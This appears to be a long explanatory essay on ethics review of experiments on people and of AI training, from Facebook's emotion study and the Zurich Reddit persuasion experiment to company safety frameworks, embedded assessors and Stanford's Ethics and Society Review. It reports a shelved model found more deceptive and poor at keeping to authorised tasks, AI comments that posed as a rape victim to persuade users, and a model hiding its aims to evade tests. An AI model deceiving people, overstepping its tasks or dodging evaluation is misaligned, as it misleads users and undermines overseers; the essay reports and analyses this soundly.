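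The evidence for the illusion is mixed. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, in which people often disapproved of a randomised comparison even when they accepted giving either option to everyone. Many objected that nobody had asked for consent. Fewer than 1% raised consent when a leader imposed one untested policy on everybody, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*. But *Critical Condition* (Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn, 2020) found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worse of the two policies it tested. Even if the inconsistency is real, someone could resolve it by scrutinising untested changes more instead of scrutinising tests less.

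Meyer's argument works best when the company is looking for a harm that it would then reduce, but her chapter also includes a case where customers lost more money because of what the company learned. Gary Loveman, who ran the casino company Caesars, suspected that gamblers could not tell a slot machine that kept 5% of their stakes from one that kept 7%. He put both kinds on the casino floor, and customers used them equally. Caesars then set all its machines to 7%, which Meyer says brought in more than $300 million in profit over the following decade. The experiment was well designed, but Meyer concedes that not all such learning serves customers equally well.

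Her defence of OkCupid is weaker than her defence of Facebook. She argues that the site did not withhold anything it knew to be accurate, because it did not yet know whether its algorithm worked. But it knew what number the algorithm had produced, and it showed users a different one.

Meyer and Grimmelmann disagree less than the dispute suggested. Meyer thinks an IRB could legitimately have approved the Facebook study with a waiver of consent, and she recommends that companies try something like IRB review, because the person who most wants to run a study is poorly placed to judge it. They mainly disagree about whether the law should require that review. In October 2014, Facebook set up a stronger internal process and set its own rules for it. Eight years after the controversy, The Hastings Center's *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent* found that nobody had created standards or regulations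 to close the gap.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The researchers behind the Facebook study avoided an ethics board, but a review might not have prevented the study's problems. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments*, a 2025 paper, describes problems with consent and deception that can persist after a committee has approved a study. A much clearer example of such problems in an approved study came to light a few months later.

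Change My View is a Reddit forum with several million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without disclosing that AI had written them, although the forum's rules required it.

The researchers compared three approaches. In the first, a model saw only the post it was answering. In the second, it also received a profile of the poster, including age, gender, ethnicity, location and political leanings, which another model had inferred from the person's earlier posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The researchers falsely told the models that the forum's users had given informed consent. They said they had read each comment before posting it, but some they posted were written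 as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and earned more than 100 deltas. In a draft paper, the researchers reported success rates of 9% to 18%, depending on the approach, or three to six times the rate for human commenters. The profiles made little difference, with personalised comments succeeding 18% of the time and generic ones 17%. The human rate was a loose benchmark because it included people who had quickly written a single sentence. The researchers also could not rule out that some of the users their models debated or competed with were bots.

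The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plans in April 2024. It called this study exceptionally challenging, and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. They did not do the last two. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

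The committee could not have stopped the researchers, because its assessments were only recommendations. Swiss law requires ethics approval for research on disease and the human body, but not for an experiment in political persuasion. If the Common Rule had applied, a US IRB could have blocked such a study or the later change to its design. Even then, the researchers would have had to ask for approval, since boards rarely monitor studies in progress.

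The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. By then the university had formally warned the lead researcher, but it had also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities first. Public anger and Reddit's legal threat seem to have stopped publication after the ethics process had failed to do so.

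### Consumer subject review boards

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had proposed a remedy for company experiments in September 2013, nine months before the Facebook paper appeared. His essay *Consumer Subject Review Boards* addressed firms that study customers to exploit their weaknesses. He noted that a university researcher needs permission for a mild psychology experiment, while a company can investigate how to make people spend more without asking anyone.

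Calo suggested starting with principles, as the Belmont Report had done. The FTC, the Commerce Department or industry itself would commission a report on the ethics of consumer research. Every company that studied consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees with different training, such as lawyers and engineers, to apply the principles under rules fixed in advance. The committee would quickly approve projects that clearly benefited consumers and look harder at others, such as a study of how many advertisements cinema audiences will tolerate before they demand their money back.

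He called the idea a thought experiment, and it had no legal force. A company that adopted it would have faced delays and created a written record of its doubts, while competitors could have ignored it without losing anything. Nobody commissioned the report on principles, so companies that later built review processes chose their own criteria.

The Obama administration's draft Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act of February 2015 would have given companies a reason to seek review, because approval would have let them use personal data in ways the bill otherwise restricted. As Meyer describes it, a company that wanted to use data in a way customers would not expect could ask for their express consent or go to a privacy review board approved by the FTC. The board could allow the use if getting consent was impractical, the company had minimised the privacy risks, and substantial benefits to people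 beyond the company outweighed the remaining risks. The draft did not become law.

### The DETOUR Act

In July 2014, Senator Mark Warner wrote to the FTC about Facebook's experiment, according to The Laboratorium's list. In April 2019, he and Senator Deb Fischer introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act. Most of the attention went to its ban on "dark patterns", designs that trick people into giving up their data, but the bill also contained the most direct attempt so far to put company experiments under review.

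The bill would have applied to online services with more than 100 million logged-in users in a 30-day period. It would have barred them from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without informed consent from each user involved, and accepting the general terms of service would not have counted as consent. The services would also have had to tell users at least every 90 days about the experiments they had been part of, and make a similar disclosure to the public.

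Each company would also have had to set up an independent review board with authority to approve, change or reject all behavioural or psychological research on its users. The company would have chosen the members, but it would have had to register the board with the FTC and disclose the members' names, qualifications, pay and conflicts of interest. The FTC could have treated violations as unfair or deceptive practices. Because the board's power would have come from consumer law, a company could not have avoided review by refusing federal money.

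Under the bill, Facebook would have needed consent from all 689,003 people in its 2012 study, with no equivalent of the Common Rule's consent waiver. The bill would not have covered OkCupid, which was too small, or the Zurich researchers, who did not run the platform they experimented on. It would probably have covered a chatbot with enough logged-in users, and the developer would have needed a board's approval to test whether a more flattering version kept people talking. The developer would not have needed approval to train the model unless it was also using the training run to study users' behaviour.

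Warner and Fischer reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, with a companion bill in the House in 2021, but none of these versions reached a vote in either chamber. One weakness was that the bill defined behavioural research so broadly that it covered the study of almost any observable action, which could have included a test of two button colours as well as an attempt to alter people's moods. A company running 10,000 experiments a year would have had to send its board about 27 a day and ask for consent to each. The bill also combined rules on experiments with rules on dark patterns, which the FTC could already pursue as deception and which California and Colorado soon addressed in their privacy laws. Only the review boards had no other route into law, and by 2019 the scandal that had inspired them was five years old.

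## How do AI companies review their own work now?

Facebook had been reviewing some of its own research for more than four years, and Microsoft for longer, when Warner and Fischer introduced the DETOUR Act in April 2019. Both companies wanted to protect the people in their studies, as an IRB does. AI developers have since added a separate kind of review to judge whether a model is too dangerous to use or release. Only this second kind covers what a training run produces.

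### Ethics committees for studies of people

Facebook announced its review process in October 2014, three months after the uproar over the News Feed experiment. In *Research at Facebook*, Schroepfer, then the company's chief technology officer, conceded that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the study. Under the new guidelines, a project needed enhanced review before it began if it focused on a particular group, such as people of a certain age, or on deeply personal matters such as emotions. Projects with academic collaborators also needed further review. The News Feed experiment would have qualified on two counts, because it studied emotions and involved academics. The reviewers were senior researchers and staff from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams.

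In 2016 two Facebook employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, published a fuller description of the company's internal review process in a law review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* presented it as the first of its kind. By then a standing committee of five employees reviewed research proposals, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You*. The committee included experts in law, ethics, communications and policy but, unlike an IRB, no one from outside the company. Senior managers decided which proposals went to the committee and which got a quicker review. These accounts are about ten years old, and Facebook, now Meta, can change the process without telling anyone.

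Microsoft's programme dates from 2013. *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) describes how the company's research division built its own submission system because industry laboratories did not have to follow the rules for university boards and might have no ethics process at all. Microsoft Research also has an IRB, which has been registered with OHRP since 2017, but registration does not give OHRP authority over studies that Microsoft pays for itself. The programme serves teams doing academic research, which does not obviously include ordinary product tests.

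*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports an experiment that both Microsoft's review programme and Princeton University's IRB approved. University students took a short course in Python or game theory, some with help from a GPT model and some without. The researchers recorded the students' screens to catch anyone using unauthorised help. The Princeton approval is useful to outsiders because they know what rules a university board normally follows.

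Google DeepMind has an internal Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) explains that academics from outside the company staff or chair it. The committee approved that paper's study, in which 4,952 people recruited online played a game in groups of four for 15 to 35 minutes. The outside academics make the committee more independent than Facebook's five employees were, although the company still decides whether to have a committee.

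The same committee gave a numbered "favorable opinion" to *Recourse for reclamation* (2024), a pilot study in which 30 people tried different ways of filtering a chatbot's language. The researchers recruited the volunteers through Google DeepMind's internal messaging channels. The risk was small, but employees may find it awkward to turn down a colleague, and an outside committee member is well placed to raise that concern.

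Other disclosures are harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) reports approval from a "Research Review Committee (IRB equivalent)". Participants received $50 an hour and a document explaining the risks. The word "equivalent" could mean that the committee followed the Common Rule closely or only that it did a similar job. The ethics statement does not list the committee's members.

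### OpenAI's outside board

A company can also hire a commercial IRB, though the board depends on fees from the companies it reviews. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab both used one, WCG, for a trial of how ChatGPT affects people's emotional well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the MIT group's paper, gives the WCG approval number.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's side of the work. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and socialised less, but the researchers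 had not assigned the amount of use, so they could not tell whether it was the cause.

OpenAI could have tested the engaging voice on its ordinary users without telling them, as Facebook had done with its News Feed. Phang and colleagues rejected this because "platform users should be informed of and opt in to any experiments" on emotional well-being. This is stricter than the Common Rule, which lets a board waive consent.

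The same paper analyses more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. Automated classifiers looked for signs of loneliness or dependence, and no person read the chats for the study. The team linked the results to internal user identifiers to follow about 6,000 heavy users over time. The abstract describes the trial as IRB-approved and the analysis of conversations as "privacy-preserving". If OpenAI could readily connect those identifiers to people, the heavy users might have counted as human subjects under the Common Rule, even though the classifiers recorded only categories.

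Anthropic also studies people. It used its model Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about AI and released the interviews with participants' consent. In another Anthropic study, people who had AI help with a coding task averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The interviewees' consent to publication protects them, but it does not show whether anyone outside the research team assessed the interview study beforehand.

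### How often AI researchers report ethics review

These examples come from researchers who chose to mention a committee, and many do not. In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) examined papers whose authors had collected new data from crowdworkers. They searched every paper accepted at two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, for words such as "annotator" and checked the matches by hand. They compared these with papers mentioning Amazon's crowdwork platform from AI journals, psychology journals and CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

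| Where the papers appeared | Years | Papers | Share mentioning ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 2018–2022 | 128 | 5% |
| NeurIPS | 2018–2021 | 143 | 10% |
| Springer AI journals | 2018–2021 | 275 | 11% |
| CHI | 2022 | 66 | 42% |
| Springer psychology journals | 2021 | 268 | 72% |

Part of the gap between AI and psychology papers comes from what they asked workers to do. About 70% of the AI conference papers asked workers to evaluate a model's output, while 95% of the psychology papers studied the workers' own behaviour. When Hawkins and Mittelstadt looked only at studies of behaviour, 10 of 22 NeurIPS papers and none of the nine ICLR papers mentioned ethics review, compared with 73% in psychology. They could not easily attribute the low disclosure to private companies, because it was low across different types of institution.

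NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2021 that asked authors about pay and IRB approval. The share of crowdwork papers disclosing pay rose from 12% to 54% in a year, but the share mentioning ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%. Authors can look up what they paid after finishing a study, but by then it is too late to get advance approval.

McKee used a language model to read the proceedings of NeurIPS and another large conference, AAAI. Of the papers with original data from human participants, 53.6% at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 reported independent ethical review, compared with 9.9% at AAAI from 2021 to 2023. The weighted average was 25.8%. The NeurIPS figure is far higher than Hawkins and Mittelstadt's, probably in part because McKee looked beyond crowdwork. Both studies measured disclosure, so they would have missed approvals that papers did not mention. They also could not count experiments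 that companies never publish.

Having no ethics board can also discourage research. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Based partly on interviews with one person in industry and two at non-profits, they found that a lack of formal ethics review made it harder to do research on people in those settings. One non-profit manager dealt with this by funding students at universities, which had their own boards.

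Three people are too few to show how common the problem is. The survey's respondents, 71% of whom worked in academia, rated the impact of ethics compliance on their research at an average of 1 on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. Technical researchers rated it 1.6, more than twice the score from researchers who study AI's social effects and do more research on people.

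### Boards that review the algorithm

Some organisations have boards that review algorithms whether or not human subjects research is involved. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports on summer 2023 interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight had such a board at their organisation: four in health, two in finance, one in government and one in technology. None considered an IRB sufficient for reviewing algorithms. They pointed out that IRBs deal with research, exempt many data projects and do not monitor products over the long term.

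Five of the eight boards, all in health or finance, could stop an algorithm's development or use. The technology company's board reviewed documentation and had no power to decide. In finance, a low-risk model might get approval almost instantly and a complex one in two to four weeks. One health interviewee described a process that took more than a year. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit.

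The sample is small, and Hadley and colleagues did not set out to study frontier developers. But the pattern makes sense, because banks and hospitals already had regulators and risk departments before they had AI. Interviewees most often credited links to existing oversight for making internal review work. They had much more trouble saying how to tell whether it had worked, and one suggested not being sued as a measure.

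### What safety frameworks require

In 2017, DeepMind already had two separate ethics groups, a publicly known one and a secret one that dealt with artificial general intelligence, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman described artificial general intelligence as a problem 10 to 30 years away.

Developers now handle such dangers mainly through safety frameworks, written policies that link a model's abilities to safeguards. Staff test whether a model can, for example, help a beginner make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer system. If the model reaches a threshold in the framework, the company must add protections, such as filters on dangerous answers or tighter security around the weights, before going further.

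Few of these requirements apply before training. Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, came closest to setting such requirements. The company promised to pause training if it could not meet the safety requirements for the more capable model it was building. It also promised to test models during training each time effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in method, quadrupled. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if competitors continued.

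The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal group of safety staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

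A check just before release can come too late if employees are already using the model. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers some agents that only its own staff use. Google DeepMind had required reviews before public launches, and in September 2025 it extended them to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Because the frameworks depend on test results, most of the firm obligations begin only once there is a model to test.

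### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

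This is good evidence that internal review can hurt a company commercially. Training such a model is expensive, and OpenAI gave up a launch while its competitors were releasing new models every few weeks. The company has since acknowledged, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

But the review came after the training run, when someone could already misuse or steal the model. Not releasing a model also does not by itself stop employees from using it. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what a failure meant, so outsiders could not tell how narrowly the model had failed or whether an earlier model would have passed. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news of the cancellation.

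### Outside assessors inside the companies

Within two months, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they would let outsiders examine their work more closely. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

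In mid-November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

A company's right to edit can be broader than it first appears. In a separate project, Anthropic let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford analyse about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Its only say over the content of their work was the right to review it for user privacy, confidential information, material that could help people break its usage policies, and accuracy. The first three are fairly specific, but researchers and a company can disagree about what is accurate, especially when the findings are unflattering.

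The assessors have access like that of bank examiners, but not the same authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot ask her to leave. The AI companies have announced no power for the assessors to stop a training run or a release. If METR finds something alarming at Anthropic, it can tell the company and then the public. The prospect of a critical report could be a strong deterrent, because criticism from people who have seen the evidence is hard to dismiss. Reporting will work less well if the danger is urgent or the important details are confidential.

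### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also need employees to speak frankly to them, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether employees can. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

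The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, then an outside evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

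Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and outsiders who haven't seen the messages cannot judge whether the breach or the disclosure mattered more. About five weeks later, OpenAI made METR one of its embedded assessors. The new agreement may clarify what staff can share. But an employee who remembers October may still check with a lawyer before answering METR's questions, and if the employee withholds something, METR cannot publish it even in redacted form.

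### How these reviews compare with an IRB

The table compares the companies' arrangements with an IRB's review of a study under the Common Rule.

| | IRB | Company ethics committee | Safety framework | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Often the institution's own staff, with at least one outsider | Employees at Facebook; outside academics at Google DeepMind | The company's staff and leaders | Outside organisations, with access that the company grants |
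| Timing | Before the study, and during riskier ones | Before the study | Mostly after training and before release; sometimes before internal use | While they have access, within any agreed scope |
| Power to stop work | Yes | Whatever the company gives it | The company's leaders decide | None announced |
| Written criteria | Federal regulations | The company's own guidelines | Published thresholds, which the company can change | Terms agreed with the company |
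| Outside enforcement | OHRP and the agencies that fund research | Usually none for private studies | Little, apart from laws on publishing frameworks | Mainly publicity |

An IRB is less independent than its reputation suggests. A university's board can consist almost entirely of its own professors, who may know the investigator and want her grant to succeed. METR's staff have fewer ties to Anthropic than most board members have to their own institutions. They also know far more about AI and can consider harm to the public, which an IRB's approval criteria barely mention.

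An IRB has the advantage that its institution's leaders cannot overrule its refusals or rewrite its criteria. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, could have decided that GPT-6.1 Astra was good enough, or changed the standard it had failed.

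## Can ethics review consider harm to society?

Federal rules direct IRBs to disregard the long-range effects of research findings, but a university can ask a different committee to consider them. Stanford University set up such a committee in 2020. The idea began when Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean, remarked in an email about a failed grant application that IRBs dealt with risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the application, recalled in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that her comment put into words something he had been unsure about for much of his career.

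### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) covers researchers who apply for grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Each application includes a two-part statement, about a page long for a small grant. In the first part, the researchers describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. In the second, they set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design follows them. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that they added the second part because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely.

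HAI judges scientific merit first and sends only the proposals it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one from a different field. The panel has included anthropologists, philosophers, doctors and computer scientists. Each reader scores the proposal from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned) and writes comments. Applicants see the comments but not the scores or the readers' names.

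The panel then meets to discuss the proposals that worried its readers most. It clears some proposals and asks other applicants to respond, which can take several rounds of emails or a meeting. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange lasts one to two weeks, and HAI releases no money until it ends. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

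One team wanted to build sensors to measure employees' stress at work. In its statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers or governments might use the sensors for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the researchers explained how they would protect their own data but did not address what an employer might do with a commercial version. They eventually promised to explain the privacy features and why they mattered in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although an employer who wants to monitor staff can easily ignore those explanations.

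The panel got firmer commitments from a team building AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a tutor trained to keep students engaged for as long as possible might focus on those least likely to drop out and neglect the rest. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, to test it with diverse groups of students, and to consult experts in educational equity throughout the project.

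### The first-year results

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. The panel asked 16 teams (39%) to respond to its concerns, including all six that applied for large grants, and eventually supported every proposal. For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists raised issues that the applicants had not mentioned. Those 26 included 18 of the 25 that the panel cleared without asking for a reply.

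Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who responded, 58% thought the process had influenced their project's design. With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those the panel had cleared immediately would do so only if they had to.

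The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Only four of 16 interviewees could name a concrete change to their project. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to influence them later. One said the panel's concerns were about data collection, which the team had already finished. Another, an engineer, said the last round of questions felt like "busy work" and much like dealing with an IRB.

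Some changes were substantial. Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, was designing buildings that would sense how their occupants felt and adapt to them. In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021), she said the panel had warned that employers might misuse the sensors, a possibility her team had not thoroughly considered. The team expanded its privacy research and began looking for new ways to anonymise the data.

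None of this shows that the ESR reduced harm. The researchers were judging its influence on their own work, and there was no comparison group. A few had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The ESR's founders also wrote the evaluation, although they brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews. The interviews ended in February 2021, too early to tell whether the teams would keep their promises.

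By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, accounting for over $67 million in research funds (Stanford HAI, 2024). Reviews identified a risk of bias in 80% of HAI projects and a risk of deliberate misuse in 61%. These figures show how often concerns were raised, but they don't measure whether the projects became safer. In *2026 Seed Grants*, Stanford HAI still asks anyone seeking up to $75,000 for a one-page ESR statement, and lists the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria.

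### Similar reviews elsewhere

Stanford EST Hub's *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023) reported that several major technology companies were using the ESR as a model, but did not name them. Some other universities offer advice without controlling funding. According to Pitt Research, the University of Pittsburgh has a board that discusses whether, and under what conditions, researchers should pursue work that could endanger the public or transform society. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) mentions pools of experts at Northeastern University and the University of Utah whom researchers can consult. Researchers who expect unwelcome advice can choose not to ask for it.

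The European Union has made ethics review a condition of funding on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* reports that the EU's research programme reviewed every proposal in line for a grant. Applicants completed a checklist, and at least two outside experts screened the proposals that needed a closer look. *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025) notes that in complex cases, the European Research Council writes the researchers' promises into the grant contract. The contract gives the funder a clearer way to enforce those promises than Stanford has, because its ESR relies mainly on researchers' annual reports.

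Congress has asked the National Science Foundation for something similar. Under the U.S. Code's *Research ethics* section, applicants must describe foreseeable risks to society or state that none are apparent, and the agency can consider their answers when it awards grants. The law gave the agency until August 2024 to change its application rules, but it was still asking the public for ideas on 27 August, after the deadline.

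### Why funding matters, and what a company could use instead

Most AI research at Stanford does not need an IRB's approval, but researchers there often need money. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a condition of grants, so it applies to every applicant, including those who would never attend a voluntary ethics session. It also takes place before a team has settled on its data and methods. Researchers who dislike the ESR can look for another funder. Bernstein and colleagues argue that this protects academic freedom, which is a good argument for a $75,000 grant, but it also means that the ESR cannot stop a project that has enough funding from elsewhere.

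A developer does not apply for a grant to train its next model, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make review a condition of getting other scarce resources, such as permission to hire staff or interns. For a training run, the obvious choice is computing time. The company could refuse to allocate the chips until reviewers had finished, so the review would take place before training began.

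Review would be harder to enforce at an AI company, because the company controls the chips and its executives could overrule the reviewers. HAI funds many projects and loses little if one is delayed, whereas the executives may have staked the company's next year on a single model. Bernstein and colleagues think companies might still want a review to protect their reputation and prepare for regulation. These incentives are real, but they are weakest when a competitor is about to release a better model. An investor, a large customer or a government could apply stronger pressure if the company needed its money or permission.

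### Jordan's committee for AI research

The ESR reads every proposal that its funder wants to support. David Magnus, one of its founders, said that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 40. One way to handle more proposals is to sort them by risk, but this requires clear categories. *Pushing the Limits* (2026) reports that university ethics policies often lack such categories, because they mention environmental harm but do not specify how much of it should trigger a review.

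Sara Jordan, a public administration scholar at Virginia Tech, proposed a system with such categories in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019). She borrowed most of it from biosafety committees, which also deal with uncertain hazards and scrutinise dangerous experiments more closely.

Each institution's committee would have at least seven members with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one person from outside the institution. Outsiders would make up a smaller share than on a biosafety committee. The committee would consider risks to people, animals, the environment and national security. It would not judge research methods or the overall value of AI, and it would not review basic research with only a hypothetical connection to AI.

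Researchers would submit a protocol that described the system, its expected risks and benefits, its access to networks, its cybersecurity and any potential for military use. The committee would have powers similar to those of existing review boards, so researchers would need its approval for all but the safest work. It would refer the most worrying projects to a federal committee, which Congress would have to create. Jordan also wanted a public register of projects, like those for clinical trials.

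Her four risk groups for AI are roughly as follows.

| Risk group | Possible effect | Jordan's example | Usual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to welfare or decision-making | A game that adapts to its player | Notice to the local committee |
| 2 | Limited interference, if nobody takes precautions in time | Diagnostic software that erodes doctors' own skills | Local approval |
| 3 | Significant interference, so developers should prepare countermeasures alongside the system | AI with which people form emotional bonds | Local review with federal advice, or full federal review |
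| 4 | Irreparable interference, with countermeasures still far off | A superintelligence that copies itself beyond human control | Local and federal review |

A general-purpose model could belong to the first three groups in this scheme at once, because the same model can run a game, advise a doctor and keep a lonely person company. A committee could use the highest group that applied, but before training it would have to predict what the model could do. Biosafety committees have an easier task, because scientists can often measure how infectious a known microbe is and check whether a vaccine exists. Most of Jordan's examples also concern testing or deploying a system, so her categories give little guidance on when training itself should need approval.

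The federal part of Jordan's model had changed six months before her proposal appeared. Until April 2019, an NIH advisory committee held public hearings on the most troubling DNA experiments. NIH then renamed the committee and gave it a broader role in discussing emerging technologies.

Jordan wanted one member of each committee to speak for AI systems as they became more capable, much as a veterinarian speaks for laboratory animals. Some later proposals would create IRB-like review of experiments on AI systems for the systems' own sake, rather than to protect the public. Their supporters think that some models might eventually be capable of suffering, and that treating models honestly could make a future model more willing to cooperate with people. A board might let a model refuse a small share of experiments, monitor it for signs of distress, or require researchers to tell it afterwards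 that a disturbing scenario was not real. The analogy with human consent is imperfect, because a model hiding its aims could refuse the tests most likely to expose them. Some safety tests also work only if the model does not know it is being tested.

### Review when a paper is published

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. Authors faced this question at the end of a project, and could answer that it did not apply if their paper was very theoretical. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers sent ethics advisers 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but had raised ethical concerns. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statements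 or removed problematic data.

Several referees complained on social media that the statements were poor. These were individual impressions, but an earlier British experiment with a similar task gives some reason to believe them. Nanoscience researchers applying for public grants had to list any environmental, health or social risks of their work. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had involved specialists from other disciplines.

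Computer scientists may also think that considering harm to society is someone else's job. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how they anticipate the consequences of their work, found that a "not me" attitude was common. It also observes that researchers mostly use the impact statements in grant applications to advertise benefits.

The NeurIPS checklist still includes questions about ethics and social effects, but authors can answer them very briefly. *ARA* (2026), a paper on automated checks of whether research is reproducible, answers the question about the conference's code of ethics by saying that its authors reviewed and followed the code. Its answer about social effects is more useful because it considers how automated checks might affect human peer review.

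Even a thoughtful answer would come after the research. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM considered a paper on internet censorship. The researchers had used thousands of people's browsers, without their knowledge, to find out which websites were accessible. After a long debate, the conference published the paper with a note about the ethical controversy. By then the researchers had exposed those people to any risk involved. The developer of a frontier model would likewise have paid for the training run and obtained the weights before any conference received a paper. Rejecting the paper would not undo the training, and the developer could avoid review entirely by not submitting one.

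### Can a committee foresee social harm?

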